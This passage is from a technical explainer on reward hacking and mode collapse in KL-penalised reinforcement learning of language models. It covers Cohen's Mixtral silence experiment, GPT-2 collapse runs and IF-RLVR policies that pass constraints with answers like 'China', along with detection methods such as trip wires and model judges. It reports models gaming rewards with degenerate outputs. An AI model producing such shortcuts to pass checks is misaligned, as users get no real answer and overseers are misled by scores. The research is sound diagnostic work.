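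4. A predictor that favours short programs is especially slow to rule out simple behaviour.

To turn this into a theorem, Cohen and colleagues take each program in the mixture and consider an altered copy that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, then switches to seeking reward. Until that event, the two programs fit any data equally well. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the copy therefore keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight, and a policy that makes the same switch adds at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, to its divergence. This limit applies to the total over everything the policy does afterwards, however long that lasts. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

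No real language model is such a predictor, so the paper also includes an experiment with Mixtral, an open model from 2023. The policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral itself wrote the student's replies. The reward for each reply was a sentiment classifier's score between 0 and 1, and the conversation stopped at 256 tokens.

The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token but could not find a weight that worked. Once the policy discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter. When they raised the weight enough to prevent this, the policy never learned anything. They therefore gave the policy a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral for the whole conversation.

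With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. These tended to produce empty replies from the student, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. The policy also switched from double to single spacing, which fit more replies, and therefore more rewards, into the conversation. Most of the divergence came in the first few messages, because once silence had become the pattern, Mixtral itself predicted that it would continue. With 10 nats, the policy used almost its whole budget on the same strategy but carried it out less reliably.

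When asked which of two transcripts was better, GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the original Mixtral to the 20-nat policy 89% of the time and to the 10-nat policy 85% of the time. Cohen and colleagues note that a divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the policy was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral.

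The experiment supports only part of the argument. Silence is simple, and it was easy to get Mixtral to fall silent, but the third step requires the policy's behaviour to be simple because it maximises reward, and that was not the case here. There were also few runs, three at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which was discarded because it had learned too little. The policy received reward for each reply, so some of its behaviour may come from the same incentive as rewarding every "amazing".

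In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty messages were about as frequent as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, although the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise looking at the total divergence. Spread over 256 tokens, 20 nats is 0.08 nats per token, but in the GPT-2 example it would be enough to end every text with "amazing", even if the word originally had a one-in-ten-million chance of coming last.

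## Running the penalised training: why it can miss its target

The policy that maximises the penalised reward uses "amazing" as naturally as GPT-2 does, but models trained with the penalty can still repeat a few texts. Training can miss the optimum because the model is limited, each update uses only a few hundred samples, and the penalty is an estimate.

### Seventeen penalised runs on GPT-2

Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 with a KL penalty on the same 17 rules they had used for plain REINFORCE. They followed the recipe of Ziegler and colleagues, which uses PPO, with batches of 256 texts. The penalty weight β started at 0.2, and the program adjusted it to hold the divergence near 6 nats.

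On average, the penalty kept policies closer to GPT-2 than plain REINFORCE did. The penalised policies also passed slightly more often than policies trained with the method that Khalifa and colleagues propose, which aims directly at the filtered model. But their texts were less varied than that method's, and training was much less stable. In 5 of the 17 runs, much of the variety disappeared. The comparison somewhat favours the proposed method, because its batches contained 2,048 texts, eight times as many as the penalised runs used.

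The clearest collapse came in the run with the "very positive" classifier. Out of 10,000 samples, 4,418 were the sentence about supporting journalism that REINFORCE had also produced when its reward included the text's probability. Another 3,560 were a similar newspaper notice that begins "Be the first to know". With the same rule, plain REINFORCE had produced strings such as "performance performance performance". The penalised run collapsed onto good English because the penalty takes less reward away from text that is already probable under GPT-2.

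The run must have missed its target, the optimum of the penalised objective. At that optimum, each passing text keeps the share of passing texts that it had before training. For this collapse to be the optimum, the journalism sentence would need to make up at least 44% of the very positive texts that GPT-2 writes without a prompt, which is hardly believable.

A penalised run can also fail to learn the rule at all. Khalifa and colleagues print eight texts from the penalised run for each of several target words. The target word appears in seven of the eight texts for "Vampire" and seven of the eight for "amusing", mostly in ordinary sentences. It appears in none of the eight for "Wikileaks", although those texts read normally.

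### Passing texts that training never draws

PPO, like REINFORCE, learns only from texts it samples. At GPT-2's original rates, a batch of 256 texts has a 23% chance of containing "amazing" and a 1.5% chance of containing "amusing". If the rate never rose, 3,000 batches would contain about 46 texts with "amusing". The first few passing texts to appear get all the reinforcement. Other passing texts become more likely only if the model generalises from those few.

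The starting weight of β = 0.2 made this harder. At that weight, even the exact optimum for "Wikileaks" has a pass rate of only 1.2%, so the training objective did little to encourage the word until the program lowered β. "Vampire" is about as rare, but its run succeeded, so the difference may have come from luck in the early samples.

The sampling method may also have mattered. Khalifa and colleagues list nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 among the settings for every method, which means drawing only from the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of 90%. If the program sampled its training texts this way, and not just its evaluation texts, a rare word could never appear where it fell outside that 90%.

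A larger batch would reduce these problems, but it wouldn't remove the advantage of the early leader. The imaginary policy with a separate logit for each text shows why. With the penalty, its expected update is

Δθ_i = α · π_i (R_i − F)

where R_i is the penalised reward of text i and F is the average penalised reward. The update is still proportional to π_i, the text's own probability. In the earlier example, 96 of about 100,000 texts passed. One of them started with a probability of 5 in 100,000 and the other 95 with 1 in 100,000 each. With β at 0.1, training goes through three stages:

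1. All passing texts start with a penalised reward of 1, and the most common one pulls ahead because its updates are five times as large.
2. As this text becomes more common, its penalised reward falls. It levels off at about 52% of all texts, when its penalised reward has dropped to the average of 0.07. At this point it accounts for 99.9% of the passes.
3. The other 95 texts now have a penalised reward of about 1.05, far above the average, so their probabilities rise. But each starts this stage at about 6 in a million, so the rise is very slow.

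The third stage takes about eight times as long as the first two together, and the leader's share of the passes returns to 5% only at the end of it. Anyone who stops the run during this stage gets a collapsed policy with a score of 0.07, although the best possible score is 0.31. With β at 0.01, the leader takes nearly all the probability, and the others become so rare that the correction practically never happens.

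This calculation follows the average update exactly, so it has no sampling noise. The result agrees with *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, which describes the usual explanations of collapse (too little exploration and too weak a penalty) as incomplete. A real model shares its parameters among texts, so its timing will differ from the example.

### Errors that the penalised objective hardly notices

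Penalised training in effect minimises KL(π ‖ π\*), the policy's divergence from the penalised optimum, as Korbak and colleagues also prove. Because π comes first, this divergence is an average over texts that the policy writes. A text that the policy writes often and the optimum almost never writes adds a great deal to the average, but a good text that the policy has stopped writing adds nothing directly.

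Suppose half of GPT-2's texts containing "amazing" are about travel and half are about films. With β at 0.05, the penalised optimum keeps this even split, and about 2 in a million of its texts fail. The table compares this optimum with two imperfect policies.

| Policy | KL(policy ‖ optimum) | KL(optimum ‖ policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Writes about travel, and about films only once in a million texts | 0.69 | 6.2 |
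| Writes about both equally, but 20% of its texts lack "amazing" | 2.1 | 0.22 |

Penalised training minimises the first of these divergences, so the policy that has lost half its subjects scores higher than the one that sometimes fails. The loss in score, which is β times the divergence, is 0.035 for the policy with missing subjects and 0.106 for the other. The gap is much wider when β is 0.001, since losing all the film texts lowers the score by 0.0007 and failing in 20% of texts lowers it by about 0.2.

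KL(π ‖ π\*) is often called "mode-seeking", because minimising it can concentrate the policy on one mode, a region where the target's probability is high. The other direction, KL(π\* ‖ π), is called "mass-covering". Both divergences are zero at the optimum, π\*, so the direction matters only when training can't reach that policy and has to trade one error against another.

### What GPT-2 can represent

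In a supervised experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, the best version of GPT-2 used "amazing" in only 56% of its texts, which suggests that the small model does face a trade-off.

This doesn't show that 56% is the most GPT-2 can manage. The training texts are samples from the filtered model, p, so supervised training minimises KL(p ‖ π), the mass-covering direction. In that direction, a policy that passes 56% of the time and otherwise keeps the right proportions has a divergence of only 0.58 nats, so eliminating the failures would reduce the loss only slightly. In the other direction, the same policy is about 5 nats from the penalised optimum at β = 0.05, so the failures have a much larger effect on the objective in penalised training.

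The results on the 17 rules fit this account. Khalifa and colleagues' method, which also minimises KL(p ‖ π), kept more variety than the penalised runs but still produced some texts without the required feature when training stopped. The two methods also differ in batch size and sampling, so the direction of the divergence may not be the only reason.

In a footnote, Khalifa and colleagues give an extreme example of a rule that a model can't learn. A hash function turns a text into a number that looks random. Suppose the rule accepts a text if its hash is even, so about half of all texts pass. The minimum divergence for passing every time is only 0.7 nats, far less than the 6.9 nats for "amazing". But a language model would have almost no way to learn the rule, because nothing in the wording of a text indicates whether its hash is even. The minimum divergence measures how much the probabilities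 must change, regardless of how hard the change is to learn.

### A penalty with the wrong gradient

Some estimates of the divergence, including the plain log-ratio and GRPO's estimate, have the wrong gradient when a program puts them in the loss. The table lists three common estimates, where ℓ is the log-ratio ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) for a sampled text x. The last column gives the average gradient when the program differentiates each estimate as part of the loss, treating the samples as fixed.

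| Estimate | Average value | Average gradient in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ | KL(π ‖ π₀) | 0 |
| ℓ²/2 | Close to KL(π ‖ π₀) if the two models are similar | That of KL(π ‖ π₀) |
| e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ | KL(π ‖ π₀) | That of KL(π₀ ‖ π) |

The gradient of ℓ is ∇ log π(x), so the gradient of ℓ²/2 is ℓ · ∇ log π(x), the same expression that REINFORCE uses when the log-ratio is part of the reward. The gradient of the last estimate is (1 − e^(−ℓ)) · ∇ log π(x). Because e^(−ℓ) is π₀(x)/π(x), averaging this gradient over the policy's texts gives −Σ π₀(x) ∇ log π(x), the gradient of KL(π₀ ‖ π).

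GRPO applies the last estimate to each token, and may therefore penalise the reversed divergence by accident. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) makes this point, citing Tang and Munos (2025).

The two gradients are very different for a text whose probability has changed a lot. The next table gives the factor that multiplies ∇ log π(x) for a single sampled text. A positive factor means the penalty makes the text less probable.

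| Text's probability compared with the reference | Correct gradient, ℓ | GRPO's gradient, 1 − e^(−ℓ) |
|---|---|---|
| A million times as high | 13.8 | 1.0 |
| A thousand times as high | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| The same | 0 | 0 |
| A thousandth | −6.9 | −999 |

With GRPO's estimate, the resistance to an overused text never exceeds 1, however often the policy writes it. The pull back towards a neglected text is very strong, but it acts only when the policy samples that text, which has become a thousand times less likely. In a run with small batches, most updates will therefore lack that pull, and a few will contain an enormous one.

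GX-Chen and colleagues also derive the best policy under the reversed penalty:

π(x) = β · π₀(x) / (Λ − r(x))

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For "amazing" with β at 0.2, this policy has a pass rate of 80%, compared with 13% under the usual penalty. Its passing texts still keep the reference model's proportions, because Λ − r(x) is the same for all of them. The wrong gradient therefore changes how often the best policy passes, but not its mix of passing texts, so it can't explain collapse unless training also falls short of that policy.

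It doesn't explain the GPT-2 runs either, because Ziegler and colleagues' recipe puts the penalty in the reward, where this problem doesn't arise.

### Steering towards 6 nats

The adjustment of β is a more likely cause of trouble in those runs. An adaptive controller raises β when the measured divergence is above its target and lowers it when the divergence is below. Khalifa and colleagues list the same target of 6 nats for all 17 rules, but the minimum divergence for a perfect pass rate differs from rule to rule. For each of the nine single words, the table gives this minimum, calculated from the word's rate in GPT-2's texts, and the best pass rate possible at 6 nats.

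| Word | GPT-2 texts with the word | Minimum for a perfect pass rate (nats) | Best pass rate at 6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 7 in 1,000 | 5.0 | 100% |
| China | 4 in 1,000 | 5.5 | 100% |
| Canada | 2 in 1,000 | 6.2 | 98% |
| amazing | 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 91% |
| restaurant | 6 in 10,000 | 7.4 | 86% |
| Paris | 5 in 10,000 | 7.6 | 85% |
| Vampire | 9 in 100,000 | 9.3 | 71% |
| Wikileaks | 8 in 100,000 | 9.4 | 70% |
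| amusing | 6 in 100,000 | 9.7 | 68% |

For seven of the nine words, a policy can't both pass every time and keep its divergence within the 6-nat target. Whenever the reward pushes the pass rate above the limit in the last column, the divergence exceeds the target and the controller raises β, which lowers the pass rate again.

For "US" and "China", by contrast, the best policy's divergence stays below 6 nats at every β, so the controller keeps lowering β until the divergence rises for some other reason, such as repetition or a loss of variety. By then the penalty is weak, and natural text scores only slightly higher than a shortcut.

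The controller may also have contributed to the instability. For "amazing", lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the optimum's pass rate from 13% to 96%. The policy needs many updates to reach the new optimum, so the controller may have changed β too much by the time the measured divergence responds. Khalifa and colleagues report the instability but don't test its cause, so this explanation is a guess.

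Even a controller that holds the divergence at exactly 6 nats doesn't control which changes to the policy produce that divergence. In the simplified example with 25 identical positions, a policy that only raises the logit of "amazing" at every position has a pass rate of about 64% at 6 nats, compared with 91% for the best policy. The controller would set the same β for both policies.

The collapsed "very positive" run could have met its target too. Two notices made up 80% of its texts. If GPT-2 wrote each of them about once in 7,000 texts before training, the run's divergence could be as low as 6 nats. That rate is conceivable for standard notices, which recur on many web pages. If the notices were rarer than that, the controller failed to hold the divergence at its target.

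### A dispute about where collapse comes from

GX-Chen and colleagues disagree with the explanation based on the direction of the divergence. They accept that penalised training minimises KL(π ‖ π\*), but argue that this makes a model miss modes only if it is too simple to match its target. They demonstrate this with a two-peaked target. A bell curve, which has only two adjustable numbers, settles on one peak when they minimise the mode-seeking divergence and spreads over both when they minimise the mass-covering one. A more flexible distribution, with a separate probability for each outcome, matches both peaks with either divergence. They count large language models as flexible.

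In their view, the fault is usually in the target, so collapse can be the correct solution to the problem as posed. They describe two common settings that produce such targets:

- The rewards differ slightly and β is small. If two texts are equally probable under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimum at β = 0.001 makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other.
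- The rewards are equal, but one correct answer is much rarer than another under the reference model. Lowering β never helps the rarer answer, because the optimum keeps their ratio.

If both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which text is more likely under the optimal policy. In one simulation, a common outcome has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, while a rarer one has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The common outcome is more likely under the optimal policy if β is above 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13, and the rarer one is more likely if β is below that. As predicted, the simulated policies switched from the common outcome to the rarer one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

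Part of the disagreement is about what counts as variety. GX-Chen and colleagues require every high-reward text to have a high probability, whereas Khalifa and colleagues want to preserve GPT-2's own mix. The penalised optimum for "amazing" meets only the second standard. It keeps the ridge sentence far more probable than the committee sentence, as the rule's author wants. For a task such as finding several proofs of a theorem, equal probabilities would be more useful.

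Their experiment with a language model is harder to explain by the target alone. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, an open model, for a random number that was either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. They repeated the training with several random seeds and several values of β from 0.001 to 0.03. Most runs reached a reward of about 1, but in all but one of the ordinary penalised runs, the model ended up giving only one of the two answers. In most runs this was "1", which the model preferred before training.

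The optimum under their own formula keeps the original ratio of "1" to "2". A run that never answers "2" has therefore missed its target, unless the model almost never wrote "2" before training. The wording of the result also implies that some runs settled on "2". The exact optimum can never favour "2" over "1", so at least those runs must have gone wrong in training.

A small β makes this kind of drift hard to reverse. Once every answer in a batch earns the same reward, a batch-average baseline cancels the reward's contribution, and only the penalty can restore the original mix. Suppose the model gave "1" in 70% of its correct answers before training and now gives it in 99%. With β at 0.001, the penalty lowers the logit of "1" at a rate of about 0.00004. When the pass rate was 50%, the reward raised the logit of a correct answer at a rate of 0.25, nearly 7,000 times as fast.

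Training does not always cause collapse. In the same paper, Qwen3-1.7B gave about 4.0 distinct kinds of answer per creative request before training. After standard runs with a learned reward model as the scorer, it gave 4.0 with GRPO and 3.9 with RLOO, a difference well within the margin of error. One other measure of variety rose and another fell.

The abstract of the 2026 conference version, also titled *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, states the disagreement more mildly. It describes the penalty as determining both the shape of the target and the divergence that training minimises. The direction of the divergence could therefore still matter when a model can't match its target, as may be true of the small GPT-2.

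*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula for the optimum to reach the opposite conclusion, that the penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves that if the reference model gives every output a nonzero probability, so does the penalised optimum. The proof is correct, but it applies only to the optimum and rules out only probabilities of exactly zero. A text could be 10⁴³ times less probable than another and still have a nonzero probability, although no training run would ever sample it.

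## Detecting degenerate outputs during and after training

A run that has gone wrong can have a perfect pass rate and a divergence exactly on target, so someone also has to look at the outputs. Most of the checks below take little enough compute to repeat throughout training. Khalifa and colleagues drew 2,048 samples after every 10 updates to measure variety, and Goldstein and colleagues collected 200 completions on held-out prompts every 10 steps.

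### A run that reached full reward

Goldstein and colleagues used GRPO to train the open model Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain. The reward was 1 if a response satisfied every constraint in the prompt and 1/256 otherwise. By step 180, the reward had levelled off at 1, and they tested the model from that step on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | How it grades a response | Before training | Step 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
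| IFEval | Programs check the constraints | 0.712 | 0.764 |
| IFBench | Programs check the constraints | 0.270 | 0.430 |
| LIFT-Bench | Programs, and a model that judges content | 0.423 | 0.451 |
| AdvancedIF | A model applies criteria written by experts | 0.392 | 0.374 |
| ComplexBench | Rules and a model answer yes/no questions | 0.324 | 0.316 |

The IFBench score rose by 16 points, and the only warning signs are two small drops at the bottom of the table. The comparison has no margins of error. If the AdvancedIF score is roughly a pass rate over the benchmark's 1,645 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a drop of 1.8 points could be due to chance.

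The completions leave much less doubt. One task was to write a chapter of an alternate history of the Chinese revolution of 1911–12, using no word more than four times. The model answered "China". Another was to find how many solutions an equation has under three sets of conditions, in a response with quotation marks nested at least three levels deep. The correct answers are 1,771, 84 and 530, but the model wrote a long string of numbers in quotation marks, counting up to 427. Both completions earned the full reward.

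Goldstein and colleagues do not state a KL penalty weight for this run, so the run is good evidence of what the reward can produce, but it can't show whether a penalty would have helped.

### Reading samples and counting duplicates

Reading outputs comes first because it can reveal a failure that nobody thought to measure. It is best to read only outputs that pass the scorer, and to read them with their prompts, since "China" would be a good answer to some questions.

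Reading a few dozen random samples is usually enough to detect degenerate outputs. If a share f of the outputs is degenerate, the chance that n random samples contain none of them is (1 − f)ⁿ. When f is 5%, someone who reads 20 samples has a 36% chance of missing the problem, and someone who reads 60 has a 5% chance.

Someone reading samples can miss mode collapse, but a program that counts exact duplicates finds it easily given enough samples. If a policy writes one particular sentence 1% of the time, that sentence has only a 26% chance of appearing at least twice in 100 samples, but it almost certainly will in 1,000.

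For training with prompts, the count should cover several responses to the same prompt. Many questions have one short answer, so some duplication is normal, and the right comparison is the model's count before fine-tuning. Counting exact duplicates misses near-copies, such as the exclamations from the REINFORCE run on "amazing".

### Output length

In the IFTrain run, the median completion length fell from 114 words to 28.5 at step 180 and 18 at step 390. This drop was a far clearer sign of degenerate outputs than any of the benchmark scores, and median length takes one line of code to compute.

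Length is more informative when combined with the reward. Goldstein and colleagues found that completions with fewer than 30 words that still scored at least 0.8 made up 28.5% of the total at step 180 and 38% at step 390. In a run on their own training data, whose reward also covers content, the share stayed at 0% and the median length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words. The two runs' median lengths are not directly comparable, since the prompts in the latter run ask for whole documents, but the absence of any decline is informative.

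At step 180, half of the completions had fewer than 30 words, but only 28.5% of all completions were both short and high-scoring, so at least a fifth were short and scored below 0.8. The policy had apparently learned to write little even on prompts where this didn't satisfy the rule.

Median output length can hide failures at the other extreme. By step 390, the median was only 18 words, but Goldstein and colleagues also found long repetitions of a single phrase and section headings with nothing under them. A histogram of output lengths would show both groups.

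Shorter answers are not always worse, since a rule such as "at most 50 words" should shorten them. Plotting length separately for each kind of constraint helps to distinguish shortening that the rule requires from shortening that reflects a loss of quality. Yoon and colleagues did this and found that answers became markedly shorter on constraints about individual words, where the gain in pass rate and the loss of quality were largest.

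You can't detect a misplaced word in the GPT-2 texts by their length, because they all have 25 tokens, including the committee sentence and the ridge sentence.

### Repetition within a text

Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a text divided by the total number of n-word sequences. The ridge sentence has 23 words, but "the" appears five times and "of" twice, which leaves 18 different words. Its Distinct-1 is 18/23, or 0.78. It has 22 two-word sequences, and only "of the" occurs twice, so its Distinct-2 is 21/22, or 0.95. The table gives the same calculation for other texts, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

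| Text | Words | Different words | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ridge sentence | 23 | 18 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| The committee sentence | 24 | 21 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| "It was an" followed by 22 uses of "amazing" | 25 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "config" | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | none |

Distinct-n catches the repeated "amazing" but misses the other degenerate outputs. The committee sentence scores higher than the ridge sentence because adding an unrelated word increases variety. A one-word answer gets a perfect score, and so does the journalism notice, even if the policy writes nothing else. The completion that counted to 427 would probably also score well if the program ignored quotation marks, since most of its numbers appear only once.

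Longer texts tend to have a lower Distinct-n because common words recur, so comparisons should use texts of similar length. For example, when Yoon and colleagues rewarded likelihood directly, the share of unique two-token sequences fell partly because responses more than tripled in length. Cutting every response to the same number of tokens before counting would remove this effect.

### Repetition across texts

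BLEU is a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each of a model's outputs using the other outputs as references, then averages the results, so a high value means that the outputs share many phrases. Khalifa and colleagues used it because the more common Distinct-n scores measure repetition only within a single text.

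Self-BLEU is 1, the maximum, for 10,000 copies of the journalism notice. It would also be high for the "amazing" exclamations, which share phrases such as "It's amazing".

The value needs a baseline because texts that all contain "amazing" overlap somewhat more than random texts, and a larger set gives each text more chances to match another. The fairest baseline is an equal number of passing texts from the reference model, sampled with the same settings. Khalifa and colleagues similarly kept only passing texts when they plotted how often each token appeared across a set of outputs. In such a plot, a policy that has lost variety has a shorter tail of rare tokens.

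Self-BLEU compares wording, so it would largely miss a policy that writes only about travel but phrases each text differently. It would also miss bare answers to different prompts, since answers like "China" and "config" share no words.

### Likelihood under the reference model

A degenerate output can make the average log-probability per token under the reference model, given the request alone, either too low or too high.

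Bare answers make the average log-probability per token under the reference model too low. Asked to explain a Python function, the reference model would probably begin with "This function", so it gives "config" a very low probability as a complete answer. A full explanation also contains some improbable words, but its many predictable ones, such as the "of" in "instead of", raise the average. In Yoon and colleagues' main run on Qwen3-1.7B, the average fell from −1.50 nats before training to −5.91 after it, which means the probability of a typical token fell from 22% to 0.3%.

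Repetition makes the average log-likelihood too high. When the same researchers rewarded likelihood directly, the average rose to −0.68 nats. A large move from the untrained model's average, in either direction, is therefore a warning.

The next table applies this to the GPT-2 example, using the probabilities assumed earlier for "amazing" and a probability of 1 in 20 for every other token in the first two texts.

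| Text | Log-probability of the first "amazing" | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| The ridge sentence | −5.3 | −3.1 |
| The committee sentence | −11.5 | −3.3 |
| "Amazing" 25 times | −10.1 | −0.75 |

The repeated word has by far the highest average. The committee and ridge sentences have nearly the same average, since one bad token in 25 hardly changes it. But the log-probability of "amazing" itself differs by 6.2 nats between them, so the required word's log-probability is worth recording separately when a rule requires a particular word.

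An average over many responses can also hide two opposite failures. If bare answers average −5.91 and repetitive ones −0.68, a policy that gives 16% bare answers and 84% repetitive ones averages −1.50, the same as the untrained model. A histogram shows the two groups separately, so it is a better check here, as it is for length.

A training program already records divergence, but it computes it on the full prompt, including the constraint, so that number can't replace this check. Scoring the output on the request alone takes one more pass through the reference model.

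### Judging quality apart from the constraint

None of these measurements can establish whether a response answers the request. A person or a model acting as judge has to read the response and rate the answer separately from whether it satisfies the constraint.

Yoon and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge for five training runs with IF-RLVR. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without written reasoning before the answer, and an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. The penalty weight β was 0.001 throughout. The average pass rate on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while quality fell in every run, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96 on the 10-point scale.

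Some of this loss could be unavoidable if a constraint makes a good answer harder to write. Comparing the same prompts before and after training helps to test this. Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where the policy failed the constraint before training and passed afterwards, and by 1.26 points where it passed both times. In the second group, the model had already satisfied the constraint with a better answer before training, so the constraint can't explain the loss there.

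A benchmark that combines constraints and content in one score is a weaker test, because better compliance with the constraints can offset worse content. Yoon and colleagues also ran the five policies on AdvancedIF, and the share of responses that met every criterion fell clearly in only two of them. For Qwen3-4B with reasoning, the share rose from 41.13% to 44.61%, although the model's quality rating on IFBench had fallen. The same offset may also explain why the AdvancedIF score fell so little in the IFTrain run, despite answers like "China".

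### What released checkpoints can show

The same measurements work on finished models. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of released checkpoints from OLMo 3, a family of open models. The first checkpoint in each pair came after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and the second came after a further stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

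In all three pairs, the later checkpoint satisfied more IFBench constraints and gave lower-quality answers. Its responses were also less likely under the DPO checkpoint, given the request alone. These changes match those in the five training runs, so the pattern also occurs in models that people use.

The three pairs don't show what caused the change in the models' answers. The last stage of training for OLMo 3 mixed instruction following with other tasks, and any of these could have changed how the model answers. For example, a reward for correct answers to maths problems might have made it terser in general. The pairs also come from one family with similar training, so they are not three independent tests. To isolate the cause, someone would have to repeat the last stage from the same DPO checkpoint without the instruction-following prompts. The five IF-RLVR runs are better evidence on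 this point, because they trained only on instruction following.

### Trip wires

A different approach is to set traps for shortcuts that are already known. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) calls these traps trip wires. Each pairs an instruction that offers an easy shortcut with patterns that a program looks for in the response. For example, an instruction might ask for the title of a blog post in double angle brackets, like <<title>>. The program flags a response that just copies "<<title>>", because it has the right brackets but no title.

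They look for four kinds of shortcut:

- copying a placeholder such as "[name]"
- filling a list with dummy entries
- reaching a required count by repetition, as in "p p p"
- copying section markers with no real content between them

The hack rate is the share of trap instructions whose response matches at least one pattern. In a run on Qwen2.5-7B with rule-based checks as the only reward, it peaked at 65.74%. Trap instructions are chosen because they invite a shortcut, so the hack rate does not measure how often ordinary responses are degenerate. It is most useful for following one model over time or comparing runs on the same traps.

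Guo and colleagues report that training without a check on the intent of the request reached 90.0% on IFEval despite a high hack rate. Adding the check reduced that rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. The rate remained high when they used a KL penalty instead, and they conclude that KL penalties can't effectively mitigate reward hacking. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, since the only penalty weight they list is 0.005. When Yoon and colleagues varied the penalty weight β, a value ten times larger did protect quality, but it eliminated nearly all the gain in pass rate.

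For the word rule, a similar program could flag any text that uses "amazing" more than twice, or that ends in "amazing" with no punctuation before it. This catches the committee sentence and the string of repetitions, and correctly leaves the ridge sentence and the allotment poem alone. If these patterns became part of the reward, however, the policy could write "members of the public may attend. Amazing", which is no better but would escape the program. Guo and colleagues keep their trip wires out of the reward for this reason. Using the hack rate to choose among many training runs would make it less reliable in the same way, though more slowly.

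Trip wires find only the shortcuts their author has listed. "China" and "config" don't seem to match any of the four patterns.

### How far to trust a model judge

Model judges make it practical to rate quality separately, but their mistakes are mostly in one direction. Goldstein and colleagues compared several judges with human annotators on 305 responses, each paired with one requirement about its content. The annotators accepted 227 responses and rejected 78. The table shows how many of each group the judges accepted.

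| Judge | What it read | Accepted, of 227 good | Accepted, of 78 bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Full prompt and whole response | 205 | 74 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Full prompt and whole response | 224 | 68 |
| Gemma-4-31B | One requirement and the relevant passage | 221 | 45 |

When shown the whole response, both judges accepted nearly everything. Even the best arrangement accepted 58% of the responses that people had rejected. It agreed with the annotators on 83% of responses, but a judge that accepted every response would have reached 74%. Goldstein and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the responses people accepted and those they rejected. The best judge scored 0.73 out of 1.

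A lenient judge makes a decline look smaller than it is. Suppose training reduces the share of good answers from 90% to 40%. A judge that accepts 97% of good answers and 58% of bad ones would accept 93% of all answers before training and 74% after, a fall of about 20 percentage points when the true fall is 50. The direction is still right, so such a judge can be used to compare two policies, but its acceptance rate is a poor estimate of how many answers are good. Even the comparison assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same during training, which is doubtful if the policy starts to produce unfamiliar kinds of text.

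Ratings on a scale have other weaknesses. Yoon and colleagues instructed their judge to give one score covering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. Scoring depth favours long answers, so part of the fall in quality may reflect length, although length can hardly explain a score of 1 for "config". The instructions also mention how well the response conforms to the constraints, so the two measures are not fully separate.

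Judges may also prefer whichever of two answers they read first. To control for this, Yoon and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Sol each pair of answers in both orders and counted a win only if it chose the same answer both times. Order changed the verdict in at most 14% of 1,500 comparisons between IF-RLVR and a modified version of it, since 14% ended as ties and these included every order-dependent case. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and of these precautions, only having people rate a small sample, as Goldstein and colleagues did, measures how often the judge is mistaken.

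### Matching readings to failures

The table lists common combinations of readings. "Normal" means close to the reading for the reference model's passing outputs, generated from the same prompts with the same sampling settings.

| Pattern of readings | Likely failure | What to examine next |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate up, length and likelihood far down, quality down | Bare or thin answers, such as "config" | The shortest passing outputs |
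| Pass rate up, Distinct-2 down, likelihood up, often greater length | Repetition within texts | The longest passing outputs |
| Pass rate up, Distinct-n normal, many duplicates or high Self-BLEU | Mode collapse, possibly onto good English | The most frequent outputs and their share of the total |
| Pass rate up, length and variety normal, required word very unlikely where it stands | A word tacked on, as in the committee sentence | The words just before the required one |
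| Pass rate up, hack rate up | Copied placeholders or dummy content | The responses that matched a pattern |
| Pass rate up, quality down only on prompts that used to fail | Constraints that make good answers harder, or shortcuts on hard prompts | Whether a person can write a good answer that passes |
| Pass rate up, quality also down on prompts that already passed | Shortcuts that the constraint doesn't require | Answers to the same prompt before and after training |
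| Pass rate flat, everything else normal | The policy has not learned the rule | How many passing samples each batch contains |
| Pass rate up, everything else normal | None that these checks can find | A fresh random sample, read by a person |

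## Repairing the reward or the objective

Changing the reward or the objective can help once the outputs show what has gone wrong. Changing the reward so that a degenerate text earns less than a good one can deal with thin answers and misplaced words. Changing the objective keeps the 0/1 rule but trains the model toward a particular mix of passing texts, which mainly protects variety.

### Scoring the content too

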